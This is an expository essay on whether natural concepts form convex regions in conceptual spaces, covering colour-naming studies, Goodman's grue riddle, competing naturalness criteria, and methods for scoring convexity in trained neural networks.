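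Their convexity score uses the convex hull of a category, which is the smallest convex region that contains it. The score of a category C is

number of colours in C ÷ number of colours in the convex hull of C,

and the score of a vocabulary is the average over its categories, weighted by their size. For example, if one category has 40 colours and its hull contains 50, it scores 0.8. If the only other category has 60 colours and is perfectly convex, the whole vocabulary scores (40 × 0.8 + 60 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.92.

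The networks learned convex vocabularies better. Szymanik writes that ease of learning "highly correlates" with the degree of convexity, and Skinner adds that convexity was the strongest predictor of learnability in the study. This supports Gärdenfors's argument from economy of learning, which he had not tested with an experiment of this kind.

The correlation alone can't show that convexity itself makes a vocabulary easier to learn. A vocabulary with a low convexity score is likely to have irregular boundaries, and small networks learn a few smooth boundaries more easily than many irregular ones. A star-shaped category with a smooth edge might therefore be almost as easy to learn as a convex one. The experiment also concerns convexity in the space of human colour perception, so it doesn't show whether the networks represented the words as convex regions in their own representation spaces.

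### The information bottleneck

Another possibility is that colour words are convex because they are efficient for communication. Three recent studies examine this with the information bottleneck, a model that Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied to colour words in 2018.

In the model, a speaker sees a colour and forms an imprecise idea of it, represented as a probability distribution centred on that colour. The speaker then says a word, which the listener uses to reconstruct the distribution. A vocabulary's accuracy is the amount of information its words carry about the colour, and its complexity is the amount they carry about the speaker's idea. Complexity therefore grows with the number of distinctions that speakers make. Both are measured in bits. A language with a single colour word has zero accuracy and zero complexity. Four equally frequent words with sharp boundaries have a complexity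 of 2 bits, because picking one of four takes two yes-or-no choices.

An efficient vocabulary minimizes

complexity − β · accuracy,

where β represents how much accuracy is worth. Each value of β has its own best vocabulary, and together these form a frontier on a graph of accuracy against complexity. In Skinner's calculations, the complexity of the survey's languages ranges from 0.97 to 2.64 bits, and none is more than 0.34 units from the frontier. Versions with scrambled words are up to 1.73 units away.

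A word in this model has no sharp boundary, since speakers use it more often for some colours than for others. Skinner therefore devised a graded score, the degree of quasi-convexity, which measures how close a word comes to the quasi-concave membership functions described earlier. For each threshold, Skinner counts the colours whose probability is at least that high and divides by the number of colours in their convex hull. The word's score is the average of these ratios over all thresholds, and the vocabulary's score is a weighted average over its words.

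Suppose four colours lie in a row and a word applies to them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. At thresholds up to 0.1, all four colours qualify and the ratio is 1. Between 0.1 and 0.4, only the second and fourth qualify, but their hull also contains the third, so the ratio is 2/3. The average over thresholds from 0 to 0.4 is (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.

*When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity* (Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) uses this version. In Skinner's published procedure, the thresholds go up to 1, and thresholds at which no colour qualifies count as perfectly convex. The same word would score 0.90 under that procedure, so the scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

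### Whether efficiency produces convexity

Skinner compared the 110 languages with about 1,500 optimal vocabularies and 96,600 scrambled ones, made by exchanging the names of randomly chosen chips. The average convexity score was 0.99 for optimal vocabularies, 0.93 for natural languages and 0.73 for scrambled vocabularies. Across the whole sample, convexity correlated with closeness to the frontier (0.754), and Skinner concludes that convexity is an essential feature of efficient communication.

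The conclusion is too strong. Scrambling separates neighbouring colours that used to share a name, which reduces both efficiency and convexity. Many other measures of order would probably have correlated with efficiency in such a sample. Skinner also argues that convexity predicts closeness to the frontier beyond what accuracy and complexity explain. But accuracy and complexity determine a vocabulary's position on the graph, and hence its distance from the frontier. Convexity could improve the prediction only because Skinner's statistical model was linear while the frontier is curved.

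Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld repeated the comparison with 17,721 vocabularies and found a correlation of only 0.298 between efficiency and convexity. Their optimal vocabularies were on average slightly less convex than natural languages, whereas Skinner had found the reverse. Natural languages were still more convex than scrambled vocabularies with the same accuracy, complexity and closeness to the frontier, but only by 0.007. The strength of the link thus depends heavily on the details of the measurement.

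To find out which assumptions create the link, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld built small artificial worlds in which the things speakers talk about are points on a line. They varied how often speakers needed to mention each point, and whether every point had its own meaning or the points came in pairs, such as −10 and 10, that meant the same thing. They then measured the correlation between convexity and closeness to the frontier.

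| What speakers need to talk about | Meanings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All points equally | All different | 0.93 |
| Mostly the two ends | All different | 0.29 |
| All points equally | Opposite points mean the same | 0.78 |
| Mostly the two ends | Opposite points mean the same | −0.95 |

In the last of these worlds, speakers mostly talk about two distant points that mean the same thing. An efficient vocabulary uses the same word for both, and the optimal vocabularies had convexity scores of almost 0. It made little difference to convexity whether each meaning was a probability distribution with one peak or two separate peaks. Colour most resembles the world in the second row. All colours have different meanings, but people need some colours more than others, and the distribution of need in the model isn't a single smooth peak.

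Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that the distribution of needs is the most important factor. This follows partly from their score, which depends on how often speakers use a word for each point. In a language where one word covers the entire line, that word's region is perfectly convex. But if speakers mostly need to talk about the two ends, they mostly use the word for the ends, and the score falls to about 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that people rarely mention the middle of a category, even though the word applies there.

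### Convexity without efficiency, and efficiency without convexity

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, prove that neither convexity nor efficiency guarantees the other. Their example of an efficient but non-convex vocabulary uses directions on a circle. If a listener only needs to know whether to walk straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right), the two words "straight" and "turn" can be optimal. "Straight" covers 0° and 180° but not the directions between them, so it is not convex.

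All directions are equally needed in this example, so the distribution of needs is convex. The example therefore counts against Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld's conjecture that optimal vocabularies are always convex when the distribution of needs is. Gärdenfors could object that the circle is the wrong space, because it puts forwards and backwards opposite each other although they are equivalent for this listener. "Straight" would be convex in a space that treats them as the same point.

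The example nevertheless shows an assumption behind the results on colour: efficiency favours convex words when the space in which researchers measure convexity matches the similarities that matter to speakers. The model represents a speaker's idea of a colour as a cloud in CIELAB, which is also where researchers measure convexity. Colours that are close together in CIELAB are therefore easily confused, and efficient vocabularies tend to give them the same name.

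The other half of the proof uses a hypothetical group of people who talk only about shades of green and have one word for all of them. Their vocabulary may be convex, but a listener learns nothing from the word. Imel and Zaslavsky also generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour vocabularies, many of which were far from efficient. They searched for vocabularies with low accuracy, so the sample shows that convex vocabularies can be very inefficient, but not how often they are.

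Their comparison with rotated vocabularies is more informative. They rotated each language's categories around the hue circle in 39 steps, which moved the boundaries but kept the overall pattern. These rotated vocabularies were also highly convex. Only 13% of the real languages were more convex than all 39 of their rotations, whereas 93% were more efficient than all of theirs. If real and rotated vocabularies did not differ, about 1 in 40 languages (2.5%) would score higher than all their rotations on either measure. Convexity therefore distinguishes real vocabularies from rotated ones slightly, and much less well than efficiency does.

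Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld avoided rotations because equal steps along the chart of colour chips are not equal steps in CIELAB, so a rotation distorts the categories. This distortion may exaggerate real languages' advantage in efficiency, but it can't explain why the rotated vocabularies remain so convex.

This makes the colour data weaker evidence for Gärdenfors's thesis, since a vocabulary with its boundaries in the wrong places would have passed the test almost as well. It doesn't refute him, because he presents convexity as a necessary condition that may not be sufficient. Imel and Zaslavsky regard the convexity of colour words as a by-product of efficient communication. If they are right, convex concepts in a system that doesn't have to communicate, such as a neural network trained only to classify images, would need another explanation.

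### Beyond colour

There are few direct tests outside colour. In a 2016 study, which Imel and Zaslavsky summarize, Igor Douven used artificial images of containers, inspired by the linguist William Labov's work on the boundaries of words. Douven used multidimensional scaling to build a similarity space for the containers and asked people which ones were typical of a category. The typical containers formed mostly convex regions.

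The study is important because it concerns the shape of artifacts, about which Gärdenfors had made a prediction but had no space in which to test it. However, it shows only that the typical members of a category form a convex region, which can be true even if the whole category is not convex. For example, the most typical members of an L-shaped category might all lie in the square at its corner. To test the whole category, one would also have to ask people which less typical containers they still accept.

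Evidence about grammatical words is less direct. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also studied quantifiers, such as "most" and "some", and found that networks learn them more easily if they are monotone. A quantifier is monotone if adding cases can only make it true, or can only make it false. If most of ten students have passed an exam, "most" remains true when another passes. On a scale from 0 to 10 students, "most" covers 6 to 10 without a gap, so it is also convex. "An even number of" is neither monotone nor convex. But "between three and six" is convex without being monotone, so the experiment supports a stronger condition than Gärdenfors's. The scale also has only one dimension, where convexity only means having no gaps.

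Imel and Zaslavsky mention two possible counterexamples. One comes from Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, which has words that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other. On a family tree, the path from someone's grandmother to that person's grandchild leads through a parent, the person and a child, none of whom the word covers, so the category is not convex there. It would be convex if the relevant dimension were the number of generations between two people, regardless of who is older. Researchers would need similarity judgments from speakers of the language to decide between the two spaces.

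The other example comes from languages that distinguish fish from all other forms of life. Sea mammals and land mammals arguably lie on opposite sides of fish, so a category containing both but not fish would not be convex. This counts against the convexity criterion only if a language has a simple word for everything that is not a fish. If it only has a word for fish, the remaining animals need not form a natural concept.

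## How the choice of space decides what is convex

In the Northern Paiute example, the same category is convex on a scale of generations but not on a family tree. Any category is convex in some space. Even an arbitrary collection of objects is convex in a space whose only dimension has the value 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. The convexity criterion can therefore separate natural concepts from arbitrary ones only after someone has fixed the space.

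The choice also matters for ordinary words. Mormann, in *Natural Predicates and Topological Structures of Conceptual Spaces* (1993), gives the example of "reddish violet". Red and violet are neighbours on the colour circle, so reddish violet covers an unbroken arc. On a line ordered by wavelength, red and violet are at opposite ends, with yellow and green between them.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955, is the best-known case. In the version that most writers on conceptual spaces use, something is "grue" if it is green before a time t, say the start of 2100, and blue from then on. Every emerald seen so far fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but if they are grue, they will be blue from 2100 on. The riddle is why people should expect green emeralds then and not blue ones.

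Whether "grue" has a more complicated definition than "green" depends on which words you start with, so complexity is no reason to prefer "green". Suppose something is "bleen" if it is blue before 2100 and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before 2100 and bleen from then on", and would think "green" was the complicated word. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in more successful predictions.

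Gärdenfors instead looks at the shapes of the two concepts in a space of colour and time. Suppose hues from 0 to 1 are green, hues from 1 to 2 are blue, and time is counted from 2100, with earlier times negative. Green is then a straight strip covering hues from 0 to 1 at all times, so it is convex. Grue covers the green strip before time 0 and the blue strip after it. It contains the (hue, time) points (0.2, −1) and (1.2, 2). The point halfway between them, (0.7, 0.5), is green after 2100 and therefore not grue, so grue is not convex.

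But this result depends on using hue as a dimension. If we replace the hue h with a new quality that equals h before 2100 and 2 − h from then on, grue is the straight strip from 0 to 1, and green is the concept that jumps. Täljedal draws such a space for the entire colour circle, with sectors such as "yellet", which is yellow before a time t and violet afterwards. Each sector keeps the same neighbours throughout.

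The new space is hard to rule out by measurement because it only replaces the colour circle with its mirror image at time t. Any two colours that people see at the same time are the same distance apart in both spaces, so ratings of their similarity fit both equally well. The distances differ only between a colour seen before 2100 and a colour seen afterwards, and nobody can make that comparison yet.

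### Where the dimensions come from

Gärdenfors knew about this problem when he proposed the criterion. In a passage that Täljedal quotes, he wrote that "it is not difficult to construct a conceptual space" in which grue is convex. He answered that only spaces with natural quality dimensions count. In *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (1992), he suggests that some dimensions, such as colour, pitch and probably ordinary space, are innate and partly wired into the nervous system, because animals need them to find food and move around. People learn others or take them from science. In his 2000 book, he added that a person's conceptual structure adapts to reality through successful and unsuccessful interactions with the world.

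Täljedal replies that convexity then contributes nothing, since Gärdenfors rejects grue because of its dimension rather than its shape. He is right about grue, but within an accepted space convexity still excludes some concepts, such as "blue or yellow", that involve neither a date nor a strange dimension.

Täljedal also argues that people make good inductions with non-convex concepts. On a chart with the force of an impact on one axis and the state of an object, whole or broken, on the other, a fragile object is whole at low forces and broken at high ones. Its region therefore has a step in it and is not convex. Yet after seeing a few glasses break, people rightly expect the next one to break too. Gärdenfors could answer that the relevant dimension is the smallest force that breaks the object. "Fragile" then covers the low end of that dimension, which is convex. This choice is reasonable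 because fragility is a lasting property of a glass, not its current state. But as with the colour of swans, theorists need independent evidence for such choices, because otherwise no example could count against the criterion.

The appeal to evolution also has a gap, because natural selection can't have removed animals whose expectations would switch in 2100. All our ancestors lived before then, and until that date an animal that expects green things to stay green behaves exactly like one that expects grue things to stay grue. Selection could remove only animals whose expectations switched at some date in the past. Mormann adds that the evolutionary argument works just as well for the words "green" and "grue", so it gives no reason to bring in conceptual spaces.

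Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that what helps a species survive need not match how the world is. They draw on a 2024 article in which Scholz argued that Gärdenfors uses evolutionary success to explain why convex concepts work, although poor reasoning can also be adaptive. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle may outlive one that judges rustles accurately. They add that concepts of fictional things such as orcs and wizards would probably satisfy Gärdenfors's criteria. In their view, the criteria distinguish concepts that are efficient for the mind from contrived ones, but do not identify the real divisions in nature.

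This is a bigger problem for some uses of the criterion than for others. Gärdenfors can't use it to prove that people are right to expect emeralds to be green. But a psychologist who wants to predict people's inductions only needs to know which similarities people actually perceive. If a natural concept is one that people readily learn, name and generalize from, "orc" is not a counterexample, because children learn it easily.

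Mormann would choose the space that fits best with everything else people know. He compares this to physics, where scientists can't choose any metric they like for physical space, because a measuring rod should keep its length when it is moved. For colour, he appeals to the eye, which has cells adapted to particular colours but none adapted to grue. A defender of "grue" could reply that until 2100, every cell that responds to green things also responds to grue things. To deny that these are grue cells, Mormann has to assume that they will keep working as they do now. The reply is fair, but any argument from evidence gathered before 2100 needs an assumption like this, and scientists make such assumptions about everything they study.

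### Connectedness instead of convexity

Mormann also proposes connectedness as an alternative criterion. He objects that convexity is unstable, because the arc of saturated hues from blue to green is convex on the colour circle but not in the disc that also contains the duller colours. The arc is connected in both. Connectedness doesn't depend on distances, so any continuous stretching or bending of the space preserves it. He thinks theorists should not assume a metric if a weaker structure is enough.

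Vivid colours form a ring around grey. This ring is connected but not convex, since the straight line from a vivid red to a vivid green passes through dull colours. A connectedness criterion therefore correctly counts "vivid" as a natural concept directly, while Gärdenfors would have to treat it as the upper end of the saturation dimension. But connectedness also permits a concept whose region is a thin thread winding from pale yellow through dark green to bright pink, and nobody could learn such a concept from a few examples.

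Connectedness does not clearly exclude grue either. Green and blue are neighbours, so the two halves of grue touch at one point, the borderline shade at time t. Whether grue is connected depends on whether that shade counts as both green and blue. Mormann therefore uses another condition for grue, that a region of colour and time must combine a set of colours with a set of times and include each of those colours at each of those times. Green meets this condition, but grue does not, because it includes green before t and blue after t but not green after t.

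This condition also allows "blue or yellow", so Mormann suggests adding requirements such as connectedness for each set. If both dimensions are lines, the regions that satisfy the two conditions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. These are exactly the convex regions under the city-block metric, so in that case his alternative is convexity with a different metric.

Mormann proves that his condition favours grue over green if one starts from a space with grue and bleen. He claims that this space and the one with green and blue have different structures, but he proves only that translating each colour at each time into its grue-like description does not preserve the structure. Relabelling "green" as "grue" and "blue" as "bleen" at all times turns one space into an exact copy of the other. Neither topology nor geometry can therefore determine which space is right, so Mormann has to appeal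 to background knowledge as much as Gärdenfors does.

### Most convex regions are not natural concepts

Even when the space is fixed, it has far too many convex regions for all of them to be natural concepts. A temperature scale with 100 distinguishable steps has 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 5,050 unbroken intervals. All are convex, but English has common words for only a few. "Non-black" is probably convex too, if black occupies one tip of the colour space and has a flat boundary. The philosopher Carl Hempel used this concept in another puzzle about induction. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green frog would seem to be evidence that all ravens are black.

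In *What are natural concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors (2019) respond with a stronger criterion, that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A well-designed set of concepts is informative, doesn't overload memory, and can be learned from a few examples. Each concept has a prototype that represents its members well, and the prototypes of different concepts are easy to tell apart. Some of these aims conflict, because a larger set of concepts is more informative but harder to remember. The best designs make objects within a concept as similar as possible and objects in different concepts as dissimilar as possible.

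For example, one could divide a scale from 0 to 12 at 6 or at 1. Both divisions produce two convex cells. If the objects are evenly spread along the scale, their average distance from the middle of their cell is 1.5 with the division at 6 and about 2.5 with the division at 1. The division at 1 resembles the division into black and non-black, because one cell is small and the other is too varied for any prototype to represent well.

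If three equal arcs are an optimal division of a perfectly even colour circle, then so are the same arcs turned by any angle, so this criterion doesn't pick out a single division. Scholz and Vosgerau report that Douven raised this worry and answered that the optimal divisions are still a very small subset of the possible ones. The actual colour space is also uneven, which reduces the number of equally good divisions. In Imel and Zaslavsky's comparison, a related measure of efficiency distinguished real colour vocabularies from rotated ones much better than convexity did. Optimal design is therefore a more informative criterion than convexity, at least for colour.

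It doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, however. The grue-like space has the same geometry as the ordinary one, so "grue" and "bleen" divide it as well as "green" and "blue" divide the ordinary space.

### Concepts that span several domains

Convexity may also be too strict. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) argue this in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, using the earlier example of the concept "child". Under the city-block metric, the concept's region has to be a box, so it also contains a two-year-old who is 1.60 metres tall. They expect the same problem with bananas, whose sweetness depends on their colour.

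They use star-shaped concepts made of overlapping boxes, which can leave out some corners of the large box. Using the Euclidean metric everywhere would have avoided the problem, but they reject this option because domains would then no longer affect how distances combine, and because the city-block metric fits people's similarity judgments better across domains.

A low box for younger children and a high box for older ones, for example, can exclude the tall two-year-old. But star-shapedness under the city-block metric is still a strong condition, because a concept has to contain the whole box between its centre and each of its members. If the centre is an eight-year-old who is 1.28 metres tall and the concept includes a newborn of 0.50 metres, it also has to include a newborn of 1.28 metres. Moving the centre to a younger age reduces the problem for newborns but lets in very tall young children.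 Bechberger and Kühnberger acknowledge that their shapes don't exactly match the intended ones but call them an improvement.

The right shape also depends on what the region represents. A two-year-old who was 1.60 metres tall would be astonishing, but people would still call her a child. Gärdenfors said the same about yellow swans. The box may be correct if the region represents everything the word applies to, but if it represents what people expect children to be like, it should follow the correlation between age and height. Gärdenfors lists information about correlations as a separate part of an object concept, so these two regions need not have the same shape, although he doesn't say how to represent correlations.

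In *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, Strößner thinks that most arguments for convexity concern single domains such as colour, although the best examples of natural concepts, such as "apple", span several. She proposes three criteria for these concepts, based partly on how common different combinations of features are.

The first is that a natural concept should have characteristic features in several distinct spaces. For example, people recognize coffee by its smell. The region of coffee smells should match the concept closely, but it need not be convex. "Child" is a hard case because neither age nor height alone needs to match the concept exactly. Someone 1.50 metres tall could be a child or an adult. Age matches much better, but Strößner needs several characteristic features and would have to find others, perhaps in behaviour or body proportions.

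Strößner's criterion of narrowness is that a concept should not include regions where nothing occurs. If one region lies inside another and the two have the same total probability, the smaller one is preferable. This excludes one-year-olds who are 1.50 metres tall, but it conflicts with convexity. She suggests that finer concepts in a language, such as "infant", can reconcile the two, because each covers a small box with few empty corners. Narrowness would also remove yellow from the concept of a swan, since there are no yellow swans, although people would probably call one a swan. The criterion is therefore more plausible as an account of what people expect than of what a word can apply to.

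Strößner's last criterion concerns peaks of probability density, a measure of how common things are in each part of the space. She requires the density to be quasi-concave within a natural concept, which means that the points with density above any threshold must form a convex region. This is the same condition described earlier for degrees of membership. The boundaries between natural concepts then tend to follow sparsely populated parts of the space, which is one way to understand the old metaphor that concepts should "carve nature at its joints". In support, she cites experiments in which people had great difficulty learning categories whose extreme values were more common than the middle ones.

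If one dimension of the space is mane length, female lions cluster near zero and males much higher, with few animals in between. The density has two peaks, so "lion" fails the criterion in this space, although children learn the word early. Not every difference between the sexes has this effect. If two equally large groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their combined density has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, men and women whose average heights differ by 13 centimetres would produce a single peak. One could replace mane length with other features, but whether "lion" meets the criterion would then still depend on the choice of space.

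The criterion also depends on the choice of metric. Strößner treats age and height as separable dimensions, for which only boxes are convex. Under that rule, even a bell-shaped density fails the criterion, because the points above a threshold form a disc or an ellipse. The criterion is useful across domains only if the convexity of the density is measured along ordinary straight lines. But then one would have to explain why the convexity of concepts should not be measured the same way, since doing so would remove the original conflict between convexity and correlation.

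### Spaces that a network learns

Gärdenfors can appeal to human perception to fix the dimensions of colour. But in a neural network, training produces the representation space together with the concepts in it. In 1992, Gärdenfors discussed an early example, the self-organizing map. This network arranges its inputs on a line or grid so that similar inputs end up close together. He suggested that such a map could serve as a conceptual space.

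Gärdenfors and Christian Balkenius tried this with 44 parasitic wasps, each described by twelve variables and a species name. They sorted this information into four groups, including body proportions and ecology, and trained a one-dimensional map for each group. With 20 artificial neurons on each map, the network assigned 43 of the 44 wasps to the right species, and with 50 it assigned all of them correctly. But Gärdenfors noted that researchers may be unable to say what the learned dimensions represent, and that new examples can always change the map, so it is never final.

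The same is true of networks with many layers, which can also change the shape of a category from one layer to the next. For example, the numbers below −1 or above 1 do not form a convex set, but a layer that squares its input turns them into the numbers above 1, which do. Training can produce such changes for arbitrary categories as well as natural ones. Some classifiers also guarantee convex regions in the space they receive as input. A convexity score therefore describes a category in one layer at one stage of training, and fine-tuning may change it. As with human concepts, researchers need to compare natural categories with arbitrary groupings, and here the comparison should include networks trained to recognize such groupings.

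## Measuring convexity in a trained network

Researchers can run only a limited number of inputs through a neural network, so they have to estimate from a sample whether a class is convex. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) presents two scores for doing this. The Euclidean convexity score uses straight lines, and the graph convexity score uses shortest paths. Both range from 0 to 1.

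### The Euclidean convexity score

To calculate the score for one class at one layer, say "dog" at layer 6, researchers take these steps:

1. Collect the layer-6 activation vectors of all images that the network classifies as dogs.
2. Draw random pairs of these vectors.
3. Compute ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two vectors of each pair.
4. Feed each point into the layers after layer 6, as if layer 6 had produced it, and record the resulting class.
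5. For each pair, calculate the share of the ten points that the network classifies as "dog", then average over all pairs.

If seven of the ten points are classified as "dog" for one pair and all ten for another, the average is 0.85. The layer's score is the average over all classes.

Ten points can miss a gap narrower than about a tenth of the line. More fundamentally, a region with many dimensions can be far from convex even though straight lines between its points almost never leave it, as Blais and Bommireddi (2020) prove in *On testing and robust characterizations of convexity*. Their example resembles an hourglass with a very slight waist, whose radius is 1.1 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Every convex body differs from it by at least an eighth of its volume.

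In high dimensions, almost all of the hourglass's volume is near the outer edge of its two ends. A line between two points in the same half stays inside, because each half is convex. Two random points at opposite ends lie in almost perpendicular directions from the central axis, so the middle of the line between them is only about 1.1/√2 ≈ 0.78 from the axis, which is close enough to fit through the waist. Activation vectors don't fill a region evenly, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks. But it means that a score near 100% is much stronger evidence about what lies between typical members of a class than about the shape of the whole region.

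### The graph convexity score

To stay out of parts of the space that no real input reaches, the graph convexity score moves only from one real data point to another:

1. Link each data point, whatever its class, to its ten nearest neighbours. The length of a link is the Euclidean distance between the two points.
2. Draw random pairs from one class and find the shortest path along the links between the two points of each pair.
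3. Calculate the share of the points on the path, leaving out the two endpoints, that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
4. Average over all pairs, and then over all classes.

For example, suppose six images lie on a line, with dogs at 0, 3, 6 and 21 and cats at 5 and 20. To keep the graph small, we link each image only to its nearest neighbour, which gives the links 0–3, 3–5, 5–6 and 20–21.

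| Pair of dogs | Shortest path | Points in between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | Direct link | None | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 0–3–5–6 | One dog, one cat | 0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 3–5–6 | One cat | 0 |
| 0 and 21 | None | – | 0 |
| 3 and 21 | None | – | 0 |
| 6 and 21 | None | – | 0 |

The score for "dog" is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Without the three unconnected pairs, it would be 0.5. Scoring these pairs as 0 makes sense if the class consists of separate regions, but a path can also be missing because the sample is too small.

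Tětková and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition of graph convexity than the usual one. They require at least one shortest path between any two members of a class to stay in the class, while *Convexity in complex networks* (Marc and Šubelj, 2016) requires this of every shortest path. The difference rarely matters here, because two different paths are unlikely to have exactly the same length when the links have measured distances.

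### Random labels as a baseline

Whether a graph score of 20% is high depends on the number of classes. If labels are random and the C classes are equal in size, each point on a path has about a 1/C chance of belonging to the right class. Tětková and colleagues checked this by shuffling the labels in five datasets.

| Data | Classes | 1/C | Random labels, pretrained network | Random labels, fine-tuned network |
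|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Wrist-sensor recordings of activity | 4 | 25% | 25.05% | 25.07% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 9.15% | 8.51% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 5.13% | 5.12% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 12.5% | 12.74% | 12.09% |

The rules for direct links and missing paths probably explain most of the small differences. Among 50,000 photographs with 10 to 20 links each, for instance, 0.02% to 0.04% of random pairs are directly linked. These pairs score 1 whatever their labels mean, which raises the baseline from 0.1% to about 0.13%. Unconnected pairs lower the baseline, which may explain the low figures for spoken digits.

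To compare scores across different numbers of classes, the supplement to the journal version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* uses the formula

normalized score = (score − 1/C) ÷ (1 − 1/C).

Random labels then score about 0, and a perfectly convex set of classes still scores 1. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) reports a raw score of 20.5% for 27 broad categories of objects in the last layer of BEiT, an image model. The normalized score is (0.205 − 0.037) ÷ (1 − 0.037), or about 17.4%. With four classes, the same raw score would be worse than chance, and the normalized score would be −6%.

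This baseline doesn't suit the Euclidean score. Points near either end of a line are close to a real member of the class, so the network will usually assign them to that class too. A pair of dogs scores 0.8 even if the network classifies the two middle points on the line between them as "cat". A Euclidean score of 80% is therefore less impressive than a graph score of 80%, at least when there are many classes.

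### Regions that pass one test and fail the other

*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, compares Euclidean convexity to generalizing by blending known examples, and graph convexity to generalizing along the natural structure of the data. A class can allow one kind of generalization without the other.

Suppose the members of one class lie close together along a horseshoe-shaped curve, and another class forms a tight cluster in the middle, too far from the curve for the graph to link the two. Every shortest path between two members of the first class follows the horseshoe, so the graph score is 1. But a straight line from one arm to the other can pass through the cluster, so the Euclidean score is lower.

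Suppose a class consists of two tight clusters of 50 points each, and the network assigns everything between them to the same class, so the Euclidean score is 1. If no path connects the clusters, the 2,500 pairs with one point in each cluster have a graph score of 0. If the paths within each cluster never leave the class, the other 2,450 pairs score 1, and the average graph score is 0.49.

The second case can arise even in a network's last layer, where the classifier's design makes every decision region Euclidean convex. Tětková and colleagues found graph scores below 100% there, and suggest separate clusters as a plausible reason. The two scores were moderately correlated across classes (0.57), so neither can replace the other.

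### Changing the coordinates

The coordinates of a representation space are partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with 0. In such a network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant term by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then keeps the network's output exactly the same. Ideally, this rescaling would not change a convexity score either.

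The Euclidean score passes this test. It is unaffected by any invertible affine map, which multiplies each vector x by an invertible matrix A and adds a constant vector b, provided the next layer compensates for the change. For a point between x and y,

A(tx + (1 − t)y) + b = t(Ax + b) + (1 − t)(Ay + b).

The map therefore sends the midpoint of two vectors to the midpoint of their images, and likewise for every other position on the line. The ten test points are the same points in new coordinates, and the network classifies them as before.

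The graph score is guaranteed to stay the same only under isometries, such as rotations, reflections and shifts, and under uniform scaling, which multiplies all distances by the same factor. Stretching a single axis can change which points are neighbours, and therefore the graph's links and shortest paths. For example, (2, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than (0, 3) is, but doubling all horizontal coordinates moves (2, 0) to (4, 0), which makes (0, 3) the closer point.

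Dorszewski and colleagues trained affine maps to bring the similarities between a network's activation vectors closer to human judgments of which of three images is the odd one out. In the last layer of the pretrained BEiT model, the map raised the graph score from 20.5% to 25.5%. In a larger, fine-tuned version of BEiT, the map lowered the score from 71.7% to 63.6%. Two networks that produce identical outputs can therefore have different graph scores, which makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. The problem resembles choosing weights for the quality dimensions of a conceptual space, but here human similarity judgments fix the weights only if researchers bring them in, as Dorszewski and colleagues did.

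### Labels from people or from the network

The class "dog" can mean the images people have labelled as dogs (data labels) or the images the network classifies as dogs (model labels). Tětková and colleagues use model labels because they want to study the network's own decision regions. Dorszewski and colleagues use categories that people supplied.

The two choices give different results if the network makes mistakes. Suppose it classifies a photograph of a husky as a wolf. With data labels, the husky is a dog on the wrong side of the boundary, and the paths from other dogs to it may run through the wolves. With model labels, the husky counts as a wolf, so those paths are no longer part of the measurement for dogs. Measuring with model labels therefore leaves out the cases where the network's concept differs from the human one.

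Many pretrained networks have no classes of their own, so Tětková and colleagues place a linear probe on the last layer and use its predictions as labels at every layer. For photographs, the probe was correct only 46.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the fine-tuned network. High convexity under these labels therefore shows that the probe's categories are close to convex in the network, but those categories only roughly match human concepts such as "dog" or "car". Human-assigned data labels are more informative about whether human concepts are convex. The Euclidean score can't rely on them entirely, though, because it also needs labels for the points between activation vectors, which are not photographs that anyone has labelled.

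### Neighbours, sample size and hubs

The number of neighbours could in principle greatly affect the graph score. Very few links would split the graph into disconnected parts, so that many pairs score 0, while linking every two points would make all pairs score 1, whatever the shape of the class. Tětková and colleagues compared 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours on 5,000 photographs from 100 classes and found negligible differences. They also tried linking all points within a fixed distance of each other. This left many points unconnected and pushed the scores towards 0, but when they skipped the unconnected pairs, the results were close to those from the nearest-neighbour graph.

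With a small sample, the graph has to link distant points, so a path may jump across a gap that a larger sample would fill with members of another class. Mathematicians have proved that shortest paths in such graphs approach the true geodesics as the sample grows, if the data cover the surface fairly evenly and the number of links per point also increases. This guarantee is weak for a sample of 50 photographs per class in a space with 768 dimensions.

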